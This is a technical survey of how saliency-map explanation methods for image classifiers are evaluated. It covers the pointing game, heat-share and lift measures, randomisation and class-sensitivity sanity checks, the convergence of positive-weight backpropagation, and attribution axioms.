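Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, released a software library, TorchRay, that reimplements the pointing game, with help from Zhang. Rebuffi and colleagues used it in 2020 to compare methods on two networks, taking each method at its best layer. These are some of Rebuffi and colleagues' results on VOC07:

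| Method | ResNet50, all (%) | ResNet50, difficult (%) | VGG16, all (%) | VGG16, difficult (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation backprop, plain | 84.5 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 57.8 |
| Excitation backprop, contrastive | 90.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 67.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 74.0 |
| Gradient times activation | 90.2 | 81.9 | 86.4 | 74.5 |

On ResNet50 the last three methods are practically tied. On VGG16, Grad-CAM beats contrastive excitation backprop by 4.5 points on all images and by 7 on the difficult ones. Fong and colleagues had found a similar pattern on COCO, where the contrastive version led Grad-CAM by about a point on ResNet50 and trailed it by 4 to 5 points on VGG16. Neither paper explains the difference. Part of the reason may be that VGG16 ends in three fully connected layers, and excitation backprop ignores the negative weights in all of them except where the contrast corrects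 for this at the top.

The choice of layer matters even more. At most of ResNet50's earlier layers, Grad-CAM scored below the centre baseline. A claim that one method performs best in the pointing game therefore means little without the network and layer used.

Scores have since risen. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) enlarges each image to several sizes, averages the activations and gradients of the last convolutional layer over these copies, and multiplies the averages. It scored 94.2% on VOC07 and 88.8% on its difficult subset with ResNet50, but with VGG16 it scored 86.2% on VOC07 overall, slightly below Grad-CAM. Jalwana and colleagues attribute the larger gain with ResNet50 to its being the better classifier. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) raises this as a general problem with the game, because a method can do only as well as the classifier it explains. The rules ignore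 the network's classification errors, but a network that cannot recognise chairs is unlikely to yield a good "chair" map.

Some methods also need extra processing before they can be tested with the pointing game. The method of Fong and colleagues finds the region of a fixed size that best preserves the class score, so its output is a mask with no highest point. They therefore added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum, using smaller masks for COCO because its objects are smaller. This is reasonable, but the score partly reflects how well the chosen sizes suit the objects.

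### Scoring more than the highest point

The pointing game uses only the position of a map's highest value, so maps that differ greatly in where their heat lies can get the same score. In two examples from *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022), the maps for "zebra" and "person" both score hits, although 61.6% of the heat lies on the zebra and only 14.7% on the person. In two other examples, the peak narrowly misses a horse and a boat, although more than half of the heat lies on the object.

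Their weighting game measures that share directly:

$\text{Accuracy} = \dfrac{\sum_u S_u D_u}{\sum_u S_u}$

Here $S_u$ is the map's value at location $u$, and $D_u$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The object's outline is first widened slightly, because its edge may matter for recognising it. *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced the energy-based pointing game, which uses the same ratio with a box instead of an outline.

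A method can put more of its heat on the object than another method does, yet have its peak there less often. On COCO with ResNet50, Raatikainen and Rahtu found that guided backprop put 24.5% of its heat on the object and Grad-CAM++ put 20.4%. But in the pointing game, which checks whether the peak falls on the object, Grad-CAM++ scored 29.8% and guided backprop 25.9%.

*Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also reports surprisingly high accuracy for pointing at the centre. It makes the game stricter in another way, by counting a hit only if the part of the map that holds a chosen percentage of the total heat lies entirely inside the box. With a percentage near zero, this is the original game. Wang and colleagues describe plotting accuracy against the percentage and reporting the area under the curve.

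The share of heat that falls on an object depends on the object's size. If an object fills 90% of the picture, a map that spreads its heat evenly puts 90% of it on the object. *Score-CAM* observes that objects often fill most of the image in ImageNet's validation set, which makes those images unsuitable for the test. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the share of heat by the fraction of the image that the object covers. They call the result lift, and an even map has a lift of 1.

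IoU has a different problem with large objects, because it can score an uninformative map above one whose heat is all on the object. To apply IoU to a map directly, one keeps the locations above some threshold, such as half the maximum, and compares them with the annotation. Suppose an object covers 40 of an image's 100 cells. A map with all its heat in one object cell has a perfect share of heat and a lift of 2.5, but its IoU is only 1/40, or 2.5%. A uniform map has a lift of 1 but an IoU of 40%.

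Something similar happened when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran tests on PASCAL VOC 2012, where objects covered 44% of the image on average. Grad-CAM++ had the highest IoU, 42.8%, with a lift of 1.40. Their method, SVD-Fusion CAM, which combines maps from a coarse and a finer layer, had a higher lift, 1.71, but an IoU of only 26.1%. For objects covering less than a tenth of the image, SVD-Fusion CAM also had the highest IoU.

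The position of the peak also depends on the map's resolution. A map from a late layer is a coarse grid, and after enlargement its highest point is at the centre of a cell. If a small object lies between cell centres, the peak cannot count as a hit without a margin, however good the explanation. In the same paper's brain scans, the average pituitary tumour covered 0.9 of a cell in the last layer. Adding the finer layer raised pointing accuracy on these tumours from 7.3% to 27.7%, although the heat was hardly any better concentrated on them (the lift rose only from 1.63 to 1.70).

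### From location to faithfulness

Researchers who use pointing scores as evidence that a map reflects the network's reasoning need something like the following argument:

1. The network recognises an object mainly by evidence on the object itself.
2. A faithful map has its highest value at the most important evidence.
3. So a faithful map will usually have its highest point on the object.
4. An unfaithful map will hit the object much less often.
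5. So a high score in the pointing game is evidence that a method is faithful.

Critics usually dispute the first premise. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give an example similar to that of the boats and the water. If a network recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a correct map marks the road and is scored as a miss. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human labels.

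Petsiuk and colleagues' own perturbation method, RISE, offers some evidence of how often the premise fails. It covers random parts of the image and gives high values to locations that tend to be visible when the class score is high, so it measures an effect on the network without using annotations. In Fong and colleagues' rerun with ResNet50, the highest point of RISE's maps fell on the object in 86.4% of cases on VOC07 and 78.8% on the difficult subset. The premise therefore seems to hold for most VOC07 images, provided that covering parts of an image is a fair way to probe the network. On the difficult COCO images the figure was 50.0%, and the misses there could come from the network's use of context, errors in the maps, or both.

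The premise may fail in two examples from Zhang and colleagues' paper, where the map for "sink" peaks on the faucet and the map for "skis" peaks on the ski poles. They present these as typical failures and say that because the objects often appear together, the network's attention "falsely focuses" on the wrong one. If this diagnosis is right, the maps accurately show the network's mistake, yet they count as misses in the pointing game. Alternatively, the network may use the sink, and excitation backprop may have highlighted the wrong region. Covering the faucet and measuring the change in the "sink" score would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

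Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues analyse a similar case with more data. Their brain-scan classifier recognised two kinds of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, equally well, and the tumours were of similar size. But the peak of their method's map fell inside the tumour for 75.1% of meningiomas and only 23.6% of gliomas. They suggest this is because meningiomas have sharp borders, so the evidence largely coincides with the area that annotators outline, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling. The classifier may use those changes, which lie outside the outline, and a faithful map would then score badly.

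This reading is plausible, though they did not test it by altering the tissue around the tumours. All ten methods they compared hit gliomas less often than meningiomas, which suggests that the cause is not specific to one method. Still, all ten build their maps from activation grids and could share a weakness on tumours with blurred edges.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a map of sensitivity and a map of contribution can both be correct yet peak in different places. The evidence may also be spread over the whole object and its surroundings, and then we can learn little from the highest point about what the network used.

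The centre baseline tests premise 4. If faithful maps always hit and unfaithful ones hit as often as the centre does, then on the full VOC07 set a faithful map is only 1/0.695, or about 1.4, times as likely to hit as an unfaithful one. On the difficult COCO images the ratio is 1/0.194, or about 5, so a hit there is much better evidence that a map is faithful. Even weak evidence adds up over thousands of images, and a method that scores 90% on VOC07 is doing more than pointing at the centre.

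But an unfaithful method can score much higher than the centre baseline. An object detector trained on the same annotations would do very well in the pointing game without using the classifier. Real saliency methods can behave somewhat like this detector. On the brain scans, LayerCAM, which weights each location's activation by its own gradient, had the best pointing accuracy of the existing methods, yet its maps hardly changed when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the layer that assigns the classes. A good score can therefore come from a map that mostly follows the structure of the image.

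### What the game was meant to measure

Defenders of the pointing game can reply that much of this criticism overlooks the game's purpose. Zhang and colleagues designed it to compare the "spatial selectiveness" of maps, meaning how well a map picks out one class of object in a crowded scene. They noted that it takes no account of the network's classification accuracy. For someone who wants to find sinks in photographs, a peak on the faucet is a mistake even if the network used the faucet to recognize the sink. The difficult subset is a sensible test of how well a map locates the object.

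The reply supports the 2016 paper's localisation claims, but not the use of pointing scores as evidence about a network's reasoning. Some authors have been careful about this difference. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), did not expect their method to do especially well at pointing, because it is designed to find the smallest region that matters and misleading cues that the network has learned. They ran the test for completeness, and the method still beat Grad-CAM on difficult COCO images.

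Zhang and colleagues also use maps as explanations. In one photograph of a family, their map for "father" concentrates on the child, and they take this as a sign that the network's concept of a father depends on the presence of a child. In a pointing game with a box around the father, the same map would count as a miss. Evidence besides the map is needed to tell whether a peak outside the object is an error or a discovery about the network.

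*Ablation Path Saliency* argues that such misses may be the most informative cases, since they can reveal a network that relies on the background. It still gives the game a limited role, on the grounds that if several methods score highly on a network, the network probably does rely largely on the objects, and a new method should then score about as well. This argument is partly circular, because it uses maps to locate the evidence and then uses that location to judge maps. It is less circular when some of the methods, like RISE, measure changes in the network's output.

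*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) interprets misses in the pointing game by adding a second test, which checks whether the highlighted regions matter to the classifier, regardless of whether they match human intuition. If a map fails the pointing game but passes the second test, the classifier has probably learned to recognise the class by something other than the object.

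## Whether the map depends on the class and on the learned weights

A map that stays the same when the layer that assigns the classes is random cannot explain why the network chose one kind of tumour over another, even if it points accurately at the tumour. LayerCAM's maps stayed nearly the same in this test on the brain scans. Tests of class sensitivity and parameter randomisation look for this fault by changing something the map ought to depend on, either the requested class or the network's learned weights, and measuring how much the map changes. These tests can be run without knowing which pixels the network used.

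### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues devised the parameter randomisation test. They computed a map for an image with a trained network, replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, and computed the map for the same image again. The weights hold everything the network learned from its training images, so a method that gives the same map both times can't help anyone find out what the network learned. For a linear score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights always give a new map.

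The test has two versions. In cascading randomisation, the experimenter randomises the last layer, then the last two, and so on until no learned weights remain. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. In the single-layer version, the experimenter randomises one layer and leaves the rest as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

A companion test randomises the data instead. Adebayo's group shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Such a network has memorised the labels and does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method gave the same map for a CT scan whether the network was trained on true or shuffled diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

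Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the locations in each map by value and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and near 0 if they are unrelated. Adebayo's group computed it both with signed values and with absolute values, which treat evidence for and against a class alike. They also used a measure based on the directions of edges and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch and is 1 for identical maps.

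Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests, but guided backprop and guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backprop computes a gradient but sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. Adebayo's group reported that guided backprop's maps did not change however much of the network they randomised. The results depended partly on how map similarity was measured, though. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as guided backprop's did when compared using SSIM.

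One of these results was partly wrong. *When Explanations Lie* reports that a bug in the original code kept the maps of guided backprop and guided Grad-CAM identical when the cascade reached the early layers. Guided backprop's maps therefore do depend on some of the weights. But in the corrected runs, they still did not change when only the last layer, which determines the class, was random.

### Signs and dark backgrounds

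The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. After the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, a bird was still recognisable in the maps, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

This happens because both methods multiply the image by something computed from the network. Suppose an image has four black background pixels with the value 0 and four object pixels with the value 1, and the gradients at the object pixels are (4, −3, 2, −1) before randomisation and (3, 2, −4, −1) after it. Gradient times input is zero on the background both times, whatever the gradients are there. Over all eight pixels, the rank correlation between the two maps is 0.03 when signs are kept and 0.92 when absolute values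 are used. Leaving out the background lowers the correlation of absolute values to 0.40.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to develop integrated gradients, replied to an earlier paper by Adebayo's group in *A Note About*. They argued that the method seemed insensitive to the learned weights because the comparison ignored the signs of the attributions and included pixels whose attribution was zero whatever the weights.

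Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared maps made with and without the multiplication. On Inception, integrated gradients without the multiplication gave maps that looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original maps was about half as high as when the multiplication was included. In a language model that classified the sentiment of sentences, randomisation changed the maps with or without the multiplication. Each word's score in that model is a sum over many numbers that have no picture-like structure, so positive and negative values largely cancel.

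So integrated gradients does depend on the weights. But someone who looks only at the brightness of the heatmap, and not at the signs, could easily mistake a random network's map for a trained network's. That was the more important warning in the original paper, and the objections do not refute it.

### Changing the class instead

The experimenter can also leave the network unchanged and request a map for a different class. Rebuffi and colleagues did this with VGG16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. For each photograph, they computed one map for the network's most likely class and one for its least likely class, then took the rank correlation between the two maps. For one photograph, these classes were Welsh corgi and black widow spider. Because the picture contained no spider, they expected the "spider" map to be uninformative, so they treated a correlation of zero as ideal.

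Plain excitation backprop and guided backprop had correlations close to 1 at every layer, so plain excitation backprop's maps for the corgi and the spider would have been almost the same. Contrastive excitation backprop had correlations closest to zero, so its subtraction makes the map depend more on the class, as Zhang and colleagues intended.

For Grad-CAM and gradient times activation, the maps for the likely and unlikely classes were negatively correlated. Both methods add up contributions over channels, and Rebuffi's group suggest that the network has learned to treat evidence for the likely class as evidence against the unlikely one. A negative correlation is not clearly worse than a correlation of zero. If the score for one class were always the negative of the score for another, their gradient maps would be exact opposites, and a correlation of −1 would be correct.

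A comparison with the least likely class is the easiest for a method to pass. The method could give different maps for a corgi and a spider and still give the same map for every breed of dog.

Rebuffi's group also propose a remedy that can be applied to any method. Before computing the map, they adjust the weights by one small training step towards the requested class. This weakened the correlation between the two maps for nearly all methods. However, the map then describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

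### Why maps from positive weights converge

The near-perfect correlation for plain excitation backprop has a mathematical explanation, which *When Explanations Lie* sets out. Write the step probabilities between two neighbouring layers as a matrix $Z$, in which column $i$ lists how neuron $i$ shares out its probability among the neurons below. No entry is negative. If the vector $v$ selects the class to explain, the map is

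$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n v$

The paper's theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approach a limit. Unless that limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles to each other, the product of the sequence converges to a matrix of rank one, $c\gamma^\top$. All the columns of such a matrix are multiples of a single vector $c$. Multiplying it by $v$ gives

$c\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$

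The bracket is a single number, so the choice of class can change the map's overall strength but not its pattern. Any difference in strength disappears when software rescales the map for display.

The proof is easier to follow if the columns of the first matrix are pictured as arrows. None of them has a negative coordinate, and together they span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each arrow with a non-negative combination of the old ones, which must lie inside the cone. The cone therefore never widens, and under the theorem's conditions it narrows to a single direction. Ordinary gradients avoid this because negative weights can produce arrows outside the cone.

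Suppose that every layer has two neurons and that each passes 60% of its probability straight down and 40% across:

$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^n = \dfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 + 0.2^n & 1 - 0.2^n \\ 1 - 0.2^n & 1 + 0.2^n \end{pmatrix}$

The first column is the map for one class, and the second is the map for the other. After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which are easy to tell apart. After two layers they are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52). After $n$ layers the corresponding entries differ by $0.2^n$, which is 0.00032 for five layers.

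Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. *When Explanations Lie* simulated a chain of random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG16's layers. Although half of the entries were zero, the columns of the product matched to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

Convolutions converge more slowly than fully connected layers because each neuron passes its share only to nearby positions. With $1 \times 1$ convolutions, which do not mix positions, convergence happens separately at each position. The class can still affect how much of the total each position receives.

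### Measuring the convergence

*When Explanations Lie* then tested real networks in three ways, using 200 images for each of VGG16, ResNet50 and a small six-layer network. The methods tested included LRP with the z-plus rule in every layer, which gives the same maps as plain excitation backprop, apart from scale.

The first experiment compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. On one picture, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", scaled from 0 to 1, had a total absolute difference of only 0.000371.

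The second test was cascading randomisation, which split the methods into the same two groups. Maps from the converging group stayed nearly the same even when convolutional layers had random weights. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z-plus map, because LRP starts from the class score and a random layer can make that score negative. The experimenters therefore compared each map with both the original and the original with its sign reversed, and kept the higher similarity.

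For the third, they introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. It needs neither random weights nor SSIM. They placed two random vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, at an upper layer, passed each down by the method's own rules, and measured the angle between the results $r(v_1)$ and $r(v_2)$ at every lower layer:

$s = \dfrac{r(v_1)^\top r(v_2)}{\lVert r(v_1) \rVert \, \lVert r(v_2) \rVert}$

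If $s$ is 1, the two results point in the same direction and retain nothing that distinguished the starting vectors. Nearly all the modified backpropagation methods reached an $s$ of at least 0.99. For the z-plus rule, the median was within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network.

DeepLIFT was the clearest exception. It explains the difference between the class score for an image and the score for a reference image, and it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as it works backward through the layers. When the experimenters removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. This is good evidence that negative contributions keep class information in the maps.

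The paper suggests that users hadn't noticed their maps barely depended on the class because people tend to blame the network for an odd explanation, and because pictures in the usual datasets mostly contain one kind of object. If the only object in the picture is a dog, a map that always marks the most prominent object looks right.

### What the contrastive version repairs

*When Explanations Lie* accepts that contrastive excitation backprop makes the maps more sensitive to the class but argues that the underlying convergence remains. The subtraction puts negative entries in only the top matrix. The matrices below it are still non-negative, and the paper argues that with more fully connected layers the maps would again stop depending on the class.

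In the two-neuron example, a contrast that starts as (1, −1) shrinks to (0.2, −0.2) after one layer and (0.00032, −0.00032) after five. The pattern stays intact, so rescaling the map makes it visible again. Shrinkage alone therefore does no harm, apart from rounding errors.

With more than two neurons per layer, the pattern also changes. Each column of $Z$ sums to 1, so a contrast that starts with a sum of zero keeps that sum, and the pattern that all classes share cancels out. If the same matrix repeats, what remains usually converges to the next most persistent pattern or its reverse, so a very long chain would leave only two contrastive maps for 1,000 classes.

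In practice the chain of layers is much shorter than in the convergence tests, which go down to the first layers. Zhang and colleagues stop at an intermediate convolutional layer. Rebuffi's group found little correlation between contrastive maps for different classes.

*When Explanations Lie* tested LRP on VGG16 with mixed rules, where negative contributions count fully only in the fully connected layers. It found that randomising the weights mainly made whole areas of the maps brighter or darker, while the fine detail stayed the same. Contrastive maps that extend to low layers probably behave similarly, so it is safer to trust them on which area supports a class than on which edges within that area do.

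### Objections to random weights

Several researchers have criticised randomisation tests, and some reject conclusions that others had drawn about particular methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests. Guided backprop and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods under cascading randomisation. But when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image, the regions picked out by guided backprop and those versions of LRP mattered more to the prediction than those picked out by gradient methods.

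Their first explanation is that the similarity measure favours noise. For a patch from map $A$ and the matching patch from map $B$, SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the patches' average values, and the other is

$\dfrac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$

where $\mathrm{var}$ is a patch's variance, $\mathrm{cov}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $c$ a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero. If each has a variance of 0.05 and $c$ is 0.001, this factor is about 0.01, which is an excellent result in a test that rewards low similarity. Binder's group prove that, for given patch means and as long as the covariance isn't negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient maps may do well in the test for a reason that has nothing to do with explaining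 the network.

The second explanation is that a network with random upper layers still has much in common with the original. The network's output can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the early layers, which keep their weights, and $g$ is the later layers, which get random ones. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation, and this alone makes the two maps similar.

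Strong activations also tend to stay important when the weights are randomised. Suppose a neuron receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every input in the strong group is at least five times as large as every input in the weak group. If the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, a theorem in the paper implies that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total has at most about a 6% chance of matching or exceeding it. The regions with strong activations will therefore usually dominate the randomised network's map too.

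Skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, preserve even more. When Binder's group randomised a single convolution near the end of ResNet34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals. The LRP map barely changed, as a faithful map should if the network's behaviour barely changes.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how far their maps change, but they don't undermine the evidence against plain excitation backprop, because the comparison between classes uses an intact network and cosine similarity convergence doesn't use SSIM. Regions that the early layers ignore are irrelevant to every class, so maps for different classes should have something in common, but this can't justify nearly identical maps for a cat and a spaniel.

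Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. The correct maps for the trained and random networks could then look alike. ImageNet pictures, which usually show one centred object, may have the same problem. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the experimenter uses to compare the maps.

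They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random network. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined a photograph that determined the label, such as one of an espresso, with an irrelevant photograph, such as one of a baboon. The trained network's guided backprop map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both photographs. Guided backprop and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks.

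This refutes the claim that guided backprop ignores the model altogether. But every layer of the random network had random weights, so the result doesn't show that guided backprop responds to the last few layers. It is consistent with the corrected results described earlier, in which the maps were sensitive to the early layers but not to the last one.

The network's architecture matters as well. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four methods on three networks that locate and name objects. They judged by eye how the maps changed in a sample of 15 detections and gave each combination a score. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods, while Faster R-CNN scored 5 with the two versions of integrated gradients and 1 with the two versions of guided backprop. They conclude that the result depends more on the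 network than on the explanation method. The sample is small, and part of the difference arises because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backprop on that network is just the gradient.

SSIM can also err in the other direction, by overstating how similar two maps are. When Faster R-CNN's weights were randomised, its guided backprop maps developed a checkerboard pattern, whose regularity kept SSIM high even as the grid shifted across the image.

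### Repairs to the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept the idea behind the test but try to fix how it is carried out. They advise against taking absolute values and against rescaling each map to a fixed range, because the extreme values that set the range vary almost arbitrarily between methods. They also recommend randomising from the bottom layer upwards, or randomising the whole network at once, so that no trained early layers affect the result.

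To deal with noise, their Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test) adds small random disturbances to the image, computes a map for each of $N$ disturbed copies, and averages the maps before comparing them:

$\rho\left( \dfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \dfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i \right)$

Here $e_i$ is a map from the trained network, $\hat{e}_i$ is the matching map from the randomised network, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure. They suggest using 50 copies. As Binder's group would predict, gradient methods did worse under this version, while guided backprop and the z-plus rule barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet18. If averaging removes most of the noise, noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

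Their second repair, Efficient MPRT, avoids comparing the maps location by location. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the fraction of values in bin $i$. The score is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network:

$\dfrac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$

The idea behind the score is that a map of a random network should contain less information and look more disordered. If 90% of a map's values fall in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is 0.33, using natural logarithms. If randomisation then spreads the values evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is about 3.3.

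This removes the advantage that unrelated noise has under SSIM, but the bins record only how often each value occurs, not where. If randomisation moved all the heat from a dog to a cat without changing the values, the score would be zero even though the map had changed completely.

None of the ten methods scored best on all four combinations of network and dataset. Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten perform poorly in absolute terms, because none produced maps as disordered as random attributions, even when the whole network was random. That seems too harsh given Binder's theorem, which is about the forward pass and doesn't require trained early layers. A random network is still a particular function of the image, and there is no obvious reason why a faithful map of it should look like noise.

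### Input alignment as a rival explanation

The rank-one theorem covers the z-plus rule but not guided backprop, whose backward pass isn't a chain of fixed non-negative matrices. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a single explanation for both methods in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that the methods partly reconstruct the image from the neurons it activates.

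A ReLU neuron is active only if its weight vector is within 90 degrees of the input. A sum of the active neurons' weight vectors with positive coefficients therefore resembles the input. An ordinary gradient also includes negative coefficients, which reverse some of these vectors and weaken the resemblance. Guided backprop and the z-plus rule restore the resemblance by removing negative terms.

In one example, three active neurons have weight vectors of length 1 that lie at 0, 45 and −45 degrees to the input. If the backward signals are 1, −1 and 1, the ordinary gradient points about 55 degrees away from the input. Dropping the negative signal reduces the angle to 22.5 degrees. If all three signals are positive and equal, the result points in the same direction as the input.

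Zheng and colleagues prove that the filtered map can approximate the input even without learned weights. Their theorem applies to a random network with one hidden layer, enough neurons, and weights that favour no direction. A second theorem, under stricter conditions, supports extending the alignment through several layers. On this account, randomising the top of a network leaves the map intact because random weights align with the input about as well as trained ones.

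They take the rank-one theorem to imply that no change to the top layers should affect the maps. To test their own account against it, they set nearly all of those layers' weights to zero instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the theorem excludes matrices with zero columns or columns at right angles, and deleting so many weights may well produce such matrices.

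Zheng's group also tested whether large activations explain the stability of the maps. On VGG16, they computed one map from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations and another from only the smallest 10% above zero. When they started from a high layer, the two maps were practically the same, so the size of the activations made no difference there. For the z-plus rule, the rank-one theorem also predicts this result, since any starting vector should lead to the same map. The rank-one and alignment theories agree on more than the paper suggests, though only the alignment theory extends to guided backprop.

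The argument is not rigorous where Zheng's group ignore the z-plus rule's normalisation to treat the rule as a filtered gradient. They reason that software rescales the map anyway, but the rule normalises separately for every neuron, and a single rescaling at the end can't undo that.

They propose reading such maps as a record of the information that reaches the network's decision, not as a score for each pixel. On a trained VGG16, the maps kept the edges of a bird and lost the leaves and branches behind it, so they reflect some of what the network learned to filter out. This reading could also explain the conflict Binder's group found. Covering a region that activates many neurons will disturb almost any prediction, so a method can find influential regions without showing which class they support.

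### What a pass is worth

A method can pass all of these tests without explaining anything about the network. Suppose a program uses the network's weights and the class name to seed a random number generator, then overlays the resulting noise on the image. Any change to the weights or the class would give an unrelated map, with a rank correlation near zero and a very low SSIM. Passing these tests is therefore never sufficient evidence that a method is faithful. This also applies to new methods such as GALORE, whose developers ran their own randomisation check.

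Passing the randomisation test is necessary only in a limited sense. A map should change if the network now relies on different evidence, but randomising one layer of a network with skip connections may leave the evidence much as it was. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, and not to rank the methods that pass. In the version published in 2023, they warn more mildly that researchers can overinterpret the test if they make it a primary criterion for choosing a method. Yona and Greenfeld doubt that even the yes-or-no test is much use, because both methods they tried passed once the task was suitable.

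A failure is more informative than a pass, provided that the experimenter has changed something that matters. Plain z-plus maps are nearly identical for a Persian cat and a spaniel, so they can't explain why the network chose one animal over the other. Neither can plain excitation backprop run down to the same layer. Both can still show where the animal is.

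## Formal requirements on attributions

A map can change with the class and the weights, as the seeded noise generator's does, and still have its numbers in the wrong places. Some researchers therefore set requirements, called axioms, for the numbers themselves and prove which methods meet them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) took this approach in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because they could not think of an experiment that separated a faulty explanation method from a faulty network or from side effects of altering the image. A proof needs no labelled objects or altered photographs, but it is useful only to people who accept the axioms.

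### The main axioms on a two-input network

Write $\phi_i$ for the attribution to input $i$. Several axioms compare the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output:

$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$

Sundararajan and colleagues use a small network as an example:

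$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$

Its output is 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so complete attributions must sum to 1. Integrated gradients, their own method, multiplies each input's change by its average gradient on the straight line from the baseline:

$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \displaystyle\int_0^1 g_i\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\, dt$

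Here $g_i$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to input $i$. In the example, the gradient is zero on the first half of the line and (1, −1) on the second. The attributions are therefore 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, which sum to 1. Gradient times input gives (3, −1), which sums to 2 and violates the axiom.

Sensitivity requires $\phi_i \neq 0$ whenever $x$ and $x'$ differ only in input $i$ and $f(x) \neq f(x')$. Moving from (3, 0) to (3, 1) lowers the output from 2 to 1, but guided backprop assigns $x_2$ zero attribution because it discards the negative signal. The plain gradient also violates sensitivity. Moving from (3, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) lowers the output from 1.5 to 0, but the gradient at the second point is zero because the network is flat there.

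The dummy axiom complements sensitivity. It requires that $\phi_i = 0$ if $f$ never depends on input $i$. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, the second input must have zero attribution. A method that split every change in output equally among all inputs would be complete but would violate this axiom.

Implementation invariance requires $\phi(f) = \phi(g)$ if $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input. Moving the 1 inside the first ReLU gives a network $g$ that computes the same function as $f$:

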